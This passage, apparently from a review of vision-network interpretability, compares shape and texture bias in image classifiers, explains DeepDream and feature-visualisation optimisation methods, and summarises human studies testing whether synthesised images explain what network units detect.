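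However, the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape information in a photograph, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. Even a network that relies on both equally should therefore lose more accuracy after shuffling. They acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue without removing it and that shuffling adds artificial block edges. Comparing people and networks on the same alteration avoids the unequal strength. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depended on texture considerably more than people did.

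Much of the remaining dispute concerns the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues count any region whose statistics are the same everywhere as a texture, including a mass of bottles, even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would class those outlines as local shape. Cutting a 224-pixel image into a 6×6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels wide, while a 3×3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide. ResNet-50 performed fairly well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones. This suggests that it needs structures larger than the grain of fur but smaller than the outline of an animal, which both groups can accept.

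### Damage from stylisation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined the cue-conflict images and found many in which one cue was almost absent. In a keyboard with elephant texture, for example, the keyboard is unrecognisable. Across various ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy on these images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when the networks could choose from all 1,000 classes. It rose to 20% and 30% when they could choose only from the test's 16 categories. This restriction can turn a wrong answer into a right one, because if a network's first choice is outside those categories, such as "indri", its highest-ranked choice within them is scored instead.

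The low accuracy for shape could mean either that stylisation damaged the shapes or that the network prefers texture, so data from people are better evidence of damage. Kim and colleagues had 88 participants identify images from the cue-conflict test and from a new test of their own, then calculated how well the participants agreed (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For shape, agreement was 0.73 on the cue-conflict images and 0.98 on the new ones. For texture, it was 0.29 and 0.80. Stylisation thus makes shapes somewhat harder for people to recognise, and textures much harder.

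A control experiment weakens the human side of the original comparison. Geirhos and colleagues told ten other participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture. These participants still showed a substantial shape bias, which the group took as a sign that shape is hard to ignore. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the participants had identified the texture in only 14.2% of cases. People had recognised almost all of the original texture images, so the difficulty comes from the blend. Either the shape distracts them or the transferred texture is no longer readable. If the texture is unreadable, the original 95.9% shape bias arose partly because participants had only one legible cue.

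### Images built with one network's features

VGG-19's Gram matrices define the texture in a cue-conflict image. Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the test images are not independent of the networks under test. The style loss matches the image to the elephant skin on exactly the measurements that a VGG network makes, which gives the network an advantage over a person in detecting the texture. VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, had the lowest shape bias of the four networks. This fits the objection, though four networks are too few to establish a pattern.

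Geirhos and colleagues used a different stylisation method, adaptive instance normalisation, for Stylized-ImageNet so that the results would not depend on a single method. But it also takes its features from VGG-19, so this doesn't answer the objection. Their control with filled silhouettes is more helpful because it involves no network and confines the texture to the object. They made these images by cutting the outline of an object out of a texture image and placing it on white. People again preferred shape, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Some of the original bias may therefore come from style transfer or from the textured background. However, a filled silhouette lacks the contours inside an object, so the two kinds of image do not test quite the same thing.

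Kim and colleagues replaced style transfer with 6,000 images of pure shape or texture cues from 20 classes. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry. For each type of cue, they averaged 1/r, where r is the correct class's position in the network's ranking of all classes. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 100 score 1, 0.5 and 0.01, which average about 0.50. Because shape and texture have separate scores, a network can do well or badly on both.

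On these images, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training raised shape bias significantly on the cue-conflict test but did not increase the use of either cue on the new test. When the group stored ResNets' weights with fewer bits, shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose and accuracy fell. The invented counts show that a drift towards guessing would have the same effect.

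The new test has its own weaknesses. It measures how well a network can use a cue on its own, not which cue wins when they conflict. The group also validated it partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, so the test's agreement with those expectations is not independent support.

### Recognising the arrangement of parts

A network that prefers shape might still respond only to contours and not to their arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity to arrangement in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used a diffusion model to make pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both images correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds on one pair in 81, or about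 1.2%.

ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of the pairs. BagNets came close to chance, so clues at the seams between neighbouring pieces are apparently not enough. Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score also predicted robustness to noise better than shape bias did (correlations of 0.81 and 0.62). A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet may therefore have learned to ignore texture without learning much more about how the parts of an animal fit together.

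### Large vision models and human errors

Newer and larger networks generally rely more on shape. In the study by Doshi and colleagues, transformers trained without labels, such as DINOv2, or with text, such as SigLIP, had the highest anagram scores, which approached those of people. One version of SigLIP succeeded with 77.8% of the pairs, compared with 23.6% for a vision transformer trained on labels. The two were the same size and about equally accurate on ImageNet, so size and accuracy alone don't explain the difference.

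Kim and colleagues tested three versions each of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP. On the researchers' own images, all six favoured shape significantly. On the cue-conflict images, all three versions of DINOv2 but only one of OpenCLIP did so. In Burgert and colleagues' experiments, CLIP came closest to people under the alterations to shape and texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with language guidance, on a small cue-conflict set made from TinyImageNet. All of these systems are image encoders. Chatbots that answer questions about pictures add a language model to such an encoder, and their answers could depend on different cues.

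A network can have a shape bias close to the human one and still make different errors from people. Suppose a person and a network each get 10 out of the same 100 images wrong. They should both miss only about one image if their errors are unrelated, and many more if they fail for the same reasons. Burgert and colleagues cite two earlier studies by Geirhos and others, from 2018 and 2021, which found that even robust networks had different patterns of error from people. Neither study included the newest models. CLIP closely matches people in average accuracy, but that doesn't show whether they fail on the same images. So far, there is no good evidence that a high shape bias comes with human-like errors.

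### The viewer's judgement and the network's answer

The cue-conflict test records how a network classifies blended images, so experimenters can count its decisions and compare them across networks. A person looking at one of these images sees a cat in elephant skin, but cannot tell from the picture that ResNet-50 will call it an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% on the same test images, a change that inspecting the images could not have revealed.

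The test also distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses to classify an image. In AlexNet, shape was easier to read from the last convolutional layer than texture, but the network's answers followed texture more often than shape.

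## Inceptionism: amplifying what a network detects

Inceptionism amplifies the features that a photograph already activates in a chosen layer. It has no target to match, unlike style transfer, which matches the activations of one picture and the Gram matrices of another. Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one, so the bird features respond more strongly at the next step, and after enough steps a detailed bird appears in the sky.

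### The DeepDream loop

The original blog post described this only in words. Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka made the exact procedure public by releasing their code with the post *DeepDream* (2015). The code is a short notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, that runs GoogLeNet. Google archived the notebook's repository, *deepdream*, in December 2023.

As before, F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. The program maximises

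½‖F‖² = ½ Σ_ik F_ik².

The derivative with respect to F_ik is F_ik, so the gradient at the chosen layer equals the activation. The code does this in one line, by copying the activations into the place reserved for the gradient. The program therefore pushes a response of 3.0 upwards 15 times as hard as a response of 0.2, and it doesn't push a response of zero at all.

The weighting matters because changing a pixel can strengthen one feature's response while weakening another's. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the stronger response at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the weaker one at a rate of 1. The derivative for the pixel is 3.0 · 0.5 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.3, so the program brightens it, even though the weaker feature is twice as sensitive to the change. The program recalculates the weights at every step, so a feature whose response grows gets more weight at the next step.

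One step of the notebook's loop goes as follows:

1. Shift the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction. This is called jitter.
2. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer. The default is the output of the module inception_4c, about halfway through GoogLeNet.
3. Use the activations as the gradient and carry it back to the pixels.
4. Divide the pixel gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the image.
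5. Shift the image back and cut off any colour values below 0 or above 255.

Jitter makes it harder to build patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the network's grid of filter positions. The division in the fourth step fixes the average change at 1.5 colour levels, whether the layer responds strongly or weakly. A blank wall therefore changes as fast as a crowded street, and the amount of change doesn't show how strongly the network responded to the original picture.

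The program takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. Each size is 1.4 times the one before, so the notebook's photograph of a sky is about 373, 522, 731 and then 1,024 pixels wide. Receptive fields have a fixed size in pixels, so a face 100 pixels wide spans more than a quarter of the smallest copy's width but only about a tenth of the largest's. By the end, the program has enlarged a face of that width from the first size to about 274 pixels and added smaller features to it. Between sizes, the program enlarges only the changes it has made and adds them to a sharper copy of the photograph, which preserves the photograph's detail.

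The photograph remains recognisable because the search starts from it and stops after 40 steps, since the objective has no term that keeps the result close to the original. The notebook also feeds the result back into the loop 100 times, each time trimming 5% of the width and height and enlarging the rest. The last frame corresponds to a region of the original only about six pixels wide, so almost everything in it comes from the network and the procedure. The search can also start from random noise. Some patterns appear more often than others. The notebook calls this "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning that many different starting images lead to the same few patterns.

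### Layers and training photographs

Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, because their filters respond to edges and their orientations. In the notebook, an early layer makes the sky look like an Impressionist painting. Higher layers produced complex features and whole objects, often in odd combinations that Mordvintsev and colleagues labelled "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". Later tutorials combine several layers. TensorFlow's version normalises each layer's contribution so that large layers don't dominate. Keras' *Deep Dream* uses four layers and gives the deeper ones more weight.

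Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that such pictures give a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. However, part of the progression doesn't depend on learning, because receptive fields grow with depth. Even random filters in a deep layer would respond to larger patterns than those in a shallow one, though depth alone doesn't explain why the large patterns look like dogs.

The group attributes the animals to the training photographs, which they say were mostly of animals. ImageNet also has many separate classes for dog breeds, and to tell them apart, a network needs features for different kinds of fur, ears, eyes and snouts. It has much less need for features that describe clouds. The soft edge of a cloud may weakly activate a feature for fur or a wing, and the loop strengthens that response even if the network would not have labelled the original photograph "dog". Because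 a filter applies the same weights everywhere, an eye can develop in any part of the sky.

Changing the training photographs tests this explanation. Many pictures in the original post came from a GoogLeNet that researchers at MIT had trained on photographs of places, and these pictures are full of buildings and landscapes. The architecture was the same, so the difference is good evidence that the objects come from training. The comparison would have been cleaner if the group had run both networks on the same photograph with the same layer and settings. The use of different networks also makes the effect of layer depth harder to judge. The towers and pagodas that fill the horizon in the post, and the rocks that turn into buildings, may owe as much to the choice of network as to the depth of the layer.

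The starting photograph also affects what appears. Towers tended to appear along horizons, while birds and insects appeared in leaves. The network can amplify only features it learned in training, and the photograph determines which of those are strongest at the start.

### Guided dreaming

The notebook also has a version that combines two images. The user supplies a guide, such as a picture of flowers, and the program records the chosen layer's activations for it. Each position in the guide has a feature vector, with one number per channel. For each position in the photograph, the program finds the guide vector that has the largest dot product with the photograph's own vector and uses that guide vector as the gradient.

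Suppose the photograph has the vector (1,2) at some position, and the guide has the two vectors (3,0) and (0,2). The dot products are

- (1,2) · (3,0) = 1 · 3 + 2 · 0 = 3;
- (1,2) · (0,2) = 1 · 0 + 2 · 2 = 4.

The program picks (0,2), which raises the second channel and leaves the first alone. If it could change the activations directly, a step of 0.1 would give (1,2.2). The dot products would then be 3 and 4.4, so it would pick the same guide vector again. The second channel would keep growing and the first would stay at 1, whereas a program that minimises the squared distance to (0,2) would stop there.

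The dot product depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. If the first guide vector were (5,0), its dot product would be 5 and the program would choose it, although the photograph's vector, (1,2), is closer in direction to (0,2). The program can therefore choose parts of the guide that activate the layer strongly over parts that resemble the photograph more closely.

The guide also limits what can appear, because the program does not amplify channels that are inactive in the chosen guide vector. Consistent with this, *Guided Deep Dreams* (2015), a blog post by a programmer who adapted the code, reports that higher layers still tended to produce dogs, but a carefully chosen guide could suppress them.

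Both guided dreaming and style transfer take features from a second picture, but only style transfer controls how much of each feature the result contains. Suppose the second picture shows flowers, and one petal is the best match for every position in the photograph. Guided dreaming can then fill the photograph with petals. In style transfer, that result would increase the style loss, because its Gram matrix would not match that of the flower picture.

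| | DeepDream | Guided DeepDream | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One photograph | A photograph and a guide | A content image and a style image |
| Objective | Strengthen the activations in a layer | Strengthen the best-matching guide features at each position | Match the activations of one image and the Gram matrices of the other |
| What is kept | Whatever the steps have not overwritten | Whatever the steps have not overwritten | The layout, through the content loss |
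| What is revealed | Features that the photograph activates, even weakly | Features of the guide that the layer relates to the photograph | What the activations and Gram matrices specify and leave open |

### The dumbbell with an arm

DeepDream amplifies the features a network detects in a photograph. An experimenter can also start from noise and adjust the image to increase a chosen target, such as the score of one class. This method produced the images of dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the person lifting it.

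This is a good example of a useful finding because it reveals a specific feature that nobody had asked for and a possible cause that other people can check. But the picture alone does not show how much the network relies on arms, because the program adds anything that raises the score, however little. If a dumbbell adds 10 to the score and an arm adds 1, the highest-scoring image has both, although the network would recognise the dumbbell almost as well without the arm.

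The simplest check is to count how many training photographs of dumbbells include an arm. If nearly all of them do, the proposed cause is plausible. A second check uses four kinds of new photographs: a dumbbell with an arm, a dumbbell alone, an arm alone, and the same background with neither. If the network relies on arms, the dumbbell score should fall clearly when the arm is missing, and an arm alone should raise the score above that of the empty background. The arm should also appear with other objects, such as a hammer, because a hand gripping something may matter more than the arm itself.

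Retraining the network on many photographs of dumbbells on the floor would provide the strongest confirmation. If the explanation is right, the network should then depend less on arms, and the arm should fade from newly synthesised pictures. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that visualisation can help correct such training mishaps, but their post reports none of these checks.

### Neurons, channels, directions and classes

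Two years later, *Feature Visualization* by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert extended the targets to the inside of GoogLeNet. Its visualizations of the middle layers showed features for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that the aim was to show what individual neurons do instead of what is "interesting to the network".

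| Target | What the program maximises |
|---|---|
| Neuron (one filter at one position) | F_ik |
| Channel | Σ_k F_ik |
| Direction | Σ_k Σ_i v_i F_ik, with a chosen weight v_i for each channel |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ_ik F_ik² |
| Class | The score of the class before its conversion to a probability |

The neuron objective depends only on pixels in one receptive field, while the channel objective sums responses across the image, so every further copy of a pattern adds to the total. If one copy gives a response of 4, four copies that don't interfere give 16. Channel visualisations therefore often repeat a pattern like wallpaper, and this repetition is weak evidence of how often the pattern occurs in real images.

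Olah and colleagues also got better pictures of classes by optimizing the score rather than the probability. Besides the effect on other classes' scores, one possible reason is that converting scores to probabilities makes the search harder.

Directions matter because a single neuron may not correspond to a single idea. One GoogLeNet neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. The group added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic. They found that random directions often seemed meaningful too, but less often than individual neurons did. They had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, and the examples they published were hand-picked.

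A simpler way to study a neuron is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate it most. But these photographs also contain whatever usually accompanies the feature. Many of the top photographs for a beak neuron might also show grass, for example. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes the neuron's response from what merely occurs alongside it, since nothing leads the program to add grass unless grass raises the response.

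### Noise, penalties and transformations

Without a constraint, these searches mostly produce noise. A 224×224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and the program can change all of them. Suppose the score changes by 0.001 on average when one value changes by one level out of 255. If the program moves every value one level in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 150, provided the derivatives stay roughly constant. A person would hardly notice the change. Natural photographs almost never contain such a coordinated pattern, so training does little to reduce the network's response to it.

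Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the noise is so fine-grained, but they think checkerboard patterns in the gradient play an important part. Their remedies fall into three groups.

Frequency penalties act directly on the fine grain. One is a total-variation penalty, and another is to blur the image slightly after every step. Both also discourage real edges, which a bilateral filter preserves better. The Fourier parameterisation also reduces fine patterns.

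With random transformations, the program favours images that still produce a strong response after small movements. It maximises the average of s(τ(x)), where x is the image, τ is a random transformation and s is the response. If τ shifts the image by up to 16 pixels in each direction, there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions. A noise pattern that produces a response of 10 at one position and zero at the others has an average of about 0.01. A patch of fur that produces 4 at every position has a much higher average of 4.

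To use a learned prior, the experimenter first trains a generator on photographs, then searches for an input to the generator whose output makes the network respond. The results look the most realistic, but as with inversion, some of the detail may come from the generator rather than the network.

### Several images for one feature

A single optimised image can be clear but misleading. Optimising an image for one GoogLeNet neuron produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward-curving edges. To test whether all these features were necessary to activate the neuron, Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them.

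They measured the difference with the Gram matrices from style transfer. If G_a and G_b are the matrices of images a and b, written out as lists of numbers, the diversity term is

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖).

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the matrices are proportional. For the matrices [[2,0],[0,2]] and [[2,2],[2,2]], the dot product is 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8 and the lengths are √8 and 4, so the similarity is about 0.71. The sum includes the pair in both orders, which gives C = −1.41. Two images with the same matrix would give −2. The program adds C to the usual objective and maximises the total, so a pair with different textures scores higher on this term. Moving the same pattern to another part of the image would not raise C, because Gram matrices do not record positions.

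For the neuron that had seemed to detect a dog's head, some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. The group then looked at photographs that activated the neuron and found that it did broadly respond to fur texture. One photograph showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Their order of work is worth copying. They formed a guess from one image, corrected it with several and checked it against photographs.

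The diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from one another, can add unrelated details such as eyes. It also doesn't always divide a feature in a natural way. One neuron responded to several kinds of balls, but the images did not separate footballs cleanly from golf or tennis balls.

### Fixed magnitudes and matched distributions

The 2017 methods worked less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made Fourier-based pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. On average, the pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do, which the group had not found in older networks such as VGG.

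Their method, MACO, stops the program from changing the mix of frequencies. An image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude r, which sets its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks lie. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases. The program can line up the waves' peaks to form an outline, but it can't make the fine waves stronger than they are in an average photograph. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so adjusting the phases alone can still produce many different pictures. The method also needs only two kinds of random transformation, cropping and added noise.

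Other classifiers recognised these images more often than those made with the Fourier method. For images made with one ResNet, VGG-16 named the intended class 90% of the time, compared with 20%. The images scored only slightly better on a standard measure of how closely a set of images resembles photographs (312.7 against 318.2 for the same ResNet, where lower is better).

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising activations. The references for a class are random training photographs of that class, and those for a neuron inside the network are the pieces of training photographs that activate it most.

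The comparison resembles the histogram loss of Risser and colleagues and finds its targets by sorting. If a channel has the activations (5,0,1,2) in the generated image and (0,3,0,1) in the reference, the largest generated value gets the largest reference value as its target, the second largest gets the second largest, and so on. The targets are then (3,0,0,1), and the mean squared difference is 1.5. A channel that is highly active everywhere, as in the wallpaper patterns, would have a large loss unless it was also highly active throughout the references.

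The sorting technique comes from research on style transfer, and VITAL is closer to style transfer than to DeepDream. It takes statistics that ignore position from a set of photographs and searches for a new image with the same statistics. Görgün and colleagues remark that some results resemble paintings by Manet.

The pictures are much easier to recognise. CLIP identified the class of 66.6% of the VITAL images for a ResNet50, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. However, the references were photographs of the class. If most photographs of dumbbells include an arm, VITAL's images will probably include one too, whether or not the network uses the arm to recognise dumbbells. The images show what the class typically looks like in the network's features, which may not be what raises the score.

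The group does address this problem for neurons inside the network. They point out that grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds even though it is irrelevant to a neuron for beaks. They therefore multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron, and match the distributions of the products. In their view, older methods also let irrelevant features in because nothing discouraged them. Olah and colleagues were more optimistic about optimisation, and both views are partly right. Optimisation doesn't directly favour grass if grass doesn't raise the neuron's response, but changing pixels to strengthen the beak can also activate other features.

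One example from Görgün and colleagues resembles the dumbbell. The channels most relevant to the pineapple class included detectors for groups of fruit, and many of the training photographs show pineapples in such groups. They call this a sign of overfitting. The relevance scores are somewhat stronger evidence than a picture alone, but testing the network on photographs of single pineapples would check this directly.

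### An image as a sum of sizes

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable pictures from CLIP without a generator or reference photographs. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of 512 numbers, and the program looks for an image whose list points in nearly the same direction as that of a caption. It builds the image from layers of different sizes:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)),

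where P_r is a small image of r×r pixels. The sizes run from 1×1 to 224×224, and the tanh function keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. The program enlarges all the layers to full size, adds them and adjusts them together.

This favours smooth pictures, much as the Fourier parameterisation does. If two pixels share one coarse value and each also has its own value, a gradient that pushes both in the same direction moves them three times as far as an equally strong gradient that pushes them in opposite directions. The full-size layer could still produce any pattern of noise on its own, but broad shapes develop faster.

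In one comparison, optimising pixels directly produced noise. Applying random transformations and averaging over several CLIP models added some structure, and using image layers of different sizes then made the picture coherent. Its frequencies were also distributed as in natural photographs. Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained to recognise images contain much of what is needed to generate them. Their method supports this, since CLIP was the only part of it trained on photographs. Running the method on a CLIP model with random weights would show how much of the smoothness comes from the image layers alone.

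Fort and Whitaker also adjust the captions. They subtract the score for "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tends to give higher scores to pictures with the caption written in them. They also subtract "multiple exposure" and add phrases about lighting and rendering. These changes make better pictures, but they hide evidence that, for CLIP, written words can stand in for the object.

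### A distribution instead of a best image

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question the search for a single best image. The image with the highest response may be a "super-stimulus" that resembles nothing the network normally processes. They ask instead how natural images would be distributed if a feature were more active than usual. Among all distributions with a given average activation, they choose the one closest to natural images:

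q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the natural distribution, s(x) is the feature's activation, β sets how much the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The invented figures below show the effect for β = 1.

| Kind of image | Activation | Natural share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of the feature | 0 | 90% | 42.6% |
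| Weak sign | 2 | 9% | 31.5% |
| Clear sign | 4 | 1% | 25.9% |
| Noise that excites the feature | 10 | One in a billion | 0.001% |

A search for the highest activation would return the noise. Here the noise stays extremely rare, while images with a clear sign of the feature become 26 times as common.

In practice, a diffusion model approximates the distribution of natural images. As it turns noise into an image, the program nudges every step to increase the chosen feature's activation. The features are directions in a version of DINOv3, a network trained without labels. They come from a type of sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time, which is one way to choose directions.

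Zhou and colleagues adjusted the methods to reach similar activations on 100 features, averaging 16.2 for theirs and 16.5 for MACO. Their images scored higher than MACO's on two automatic measures of image quality (0.58 against 0.42 and 6.8 against 4.5). The similar activations matter more, because they show that the realistic images do excite the features. The higher quality scores are less surprising, since diffusion models are designed to make good-looking images.

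### What a stronger prior costs

Most of these methods maximise s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is a response and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, or do something similar with a fixed constraint. Three invented candidate images show the effect of increasing λ.

| Candidate | s | R | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 12 | 10 | **12** | 2 | −8 |
| Patch of fur | 8 | 2 | 8 | **6** | 4 |
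| Photograph of a dog | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

With no penalty, the program returns noise. With a moderate penalty it returns fur, and with a strong one it returns the whole dog, even though the network responds to the dog least of the three. A stronger penalty makes the picture clearer, but the result depends less on the network. At λ = 10, the program would return the dog photograph even if the network did not respond to it at all.

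Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off on a vision transformer by removing parts of their method one after another. The table shows the distance between the synthesised image and photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers.

| Method | Class score | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.1 | 572 |
| Without the mask that hides unimportant areas | 5.1 | 618 |
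| Also without random crops | 8.2 | 680 |
| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier method | 3.2 | 673 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 736 |

Within each method, loosening the constraints raised the score but made the images less natural. The complete MACO still beat the complete Fourier method on both measures, so a better constraint can make images more natural without weakening the network's response. Fel and colleagues add that an image may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature, which the network uses even though it is unrelated to the object. In that case, their own method would hide the evidence that someone checking the network most needs.

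A strong response doesn't show where an image's details came from either. Zhou and colleagues generated four images for one feature, steering each more strongly than the last towards a text prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images changed greatly in meaning. Very different images can therefore produce nearly the same activation, and without a prompt, the diffusion model largely determines which one appears. The group acknowledges that their prior favours natural-looking images and may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

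One way to separate the two influences is to keep the prior and the random starting noise fixed and change the feature. Details that appear for every feature probably come from the prior. Repeating the search with a different prior tests the remaining details, because any that the feature requires should reappear.

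## Whether synthesised images explain a network's features

An optimised image strongly activates a unit. To explain the unit, a person looks at the image, recognises something in it, such as dog fur, and infers that the unit detects dog fur.

If the image synthesised for a unit looks like fur, the unit may detect fur, but the image alone doesn't prove it. The unit may respond to several things, as one GoogLeNet neuron does to cats, foxes and cars, while the image shows only one of them. The image is also an extreme input and may be unlike any photograph the network normally processes. Viewers may be reading fur into the image, since people easily see faces and animals in vague patterns. Even if the unit does detect fur, later layers may make little use of its output when they classify a picture.

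### What the highest activation leaves open

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, point out that a complete description of a function generally requires more than its extreme values. Suppose one unit adds 6 to its response for fur and 4 for eyes, while another responds with 10 only if both are present. A furry face with eyes produces the maximum response of 10 in both units, so the same optimised image fits both, even though a furry blanket produces 6 in the first and 0 in the second.

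The image that maximises a unit's response may not resemble what the unit is meant to detect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to random noise. If its response is the probability density of an image when every colour value varies independently around medium grey, the optimised image is a plain grey square, because medium grey is the most likely value for each pixel. Real samples of this noise look like television static. In a 224×224-pixel image, which has 150,528 colour values, a typical sample lies √150,528, or about 388, standard deviations from the grey square.

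An optimised image may also activate a unit through a combination of earlier activations that is unusual in photographs. Suppose the unit's response is 2a + b, where a and b are activations in the layer below. A photograph with a = 3 and b = 0 gives 6, and so does an optimised image with a = 0 and b = 6. The optimised image would then be a poor guide to what the unit responds to in photographs. Researchers can check for this by comparing how the two kinds of image activate the earlier layers. Similarly, model metamers match a photograph's activations in one layer but may still look like noise.

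*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) shows that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable. People can also deliberately make them misleading. An optimised image can't establish what a unit does in general without further assumptions about how the unit behaves away from its maximum.

### Claims that can turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on interpreting networks relies too much on intuition. An attractive picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They ask researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute, and show how to strengthen a vague claim in stages.

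| Strength | Claim | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | Such neurons could exist without being important |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names an intervention and a result that may fail to appear |
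| Strong | Switching off neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | Also predicts which images suffer and by how much |

A competing claim to the strong version is that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If so, removing a direction that spans many neurons and represents curves should impair the network more than switching off single neurons.

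Experiments on class selectivity (how much a unit's response varies between classes) show why tests of what a unit detects should be separate from tests of whether the network uses it. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that networks with more selective units did not generalise better to new images, and sometimes generalised worse. In another study, which switched off many units together, selectivity seemed mildly helpful. Switching off one unit may have little effect because others have the same function. This test also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, since the rest of the network was trained with that unit present.

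Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to only some classes, during training. They found that networks could largely do without it and sometimes became more accurate. These results suggest that a neuron that responds only to one class doesn't necessarily explain how the network recognises that class. They don't show whether the same is true of neurons that respond to features many classes share, such as fur or curves.

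### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

If an optimised image explains a unit, it should help people predict the unit's response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. They then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be correct half the time. The references were either optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet.

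In the first experiment, ten participants were correct 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. The second experiment had 23 participants and varied the number of reference images.

| References | Optimised images | Photographs |
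|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

Optimised images contained useful information, but photographs, included only as a baseline, contained more. Experts on neural networks and other participants performed equally well. Results did not differ significantly between channels chosen for their clear visualisations and channels chosen at random. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimised images were, and some found them tiring to interpret.

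One objection is that the comparison favours photographs because participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a good reply for most uses, but optimised images might still help more with unusual inputs.

The test was also deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. A participant could often succeed with a rough idea such as "something furry" without knowing whether eyes mattered, so the scores are better read as an upper limit on how well people understood the channels.

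### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

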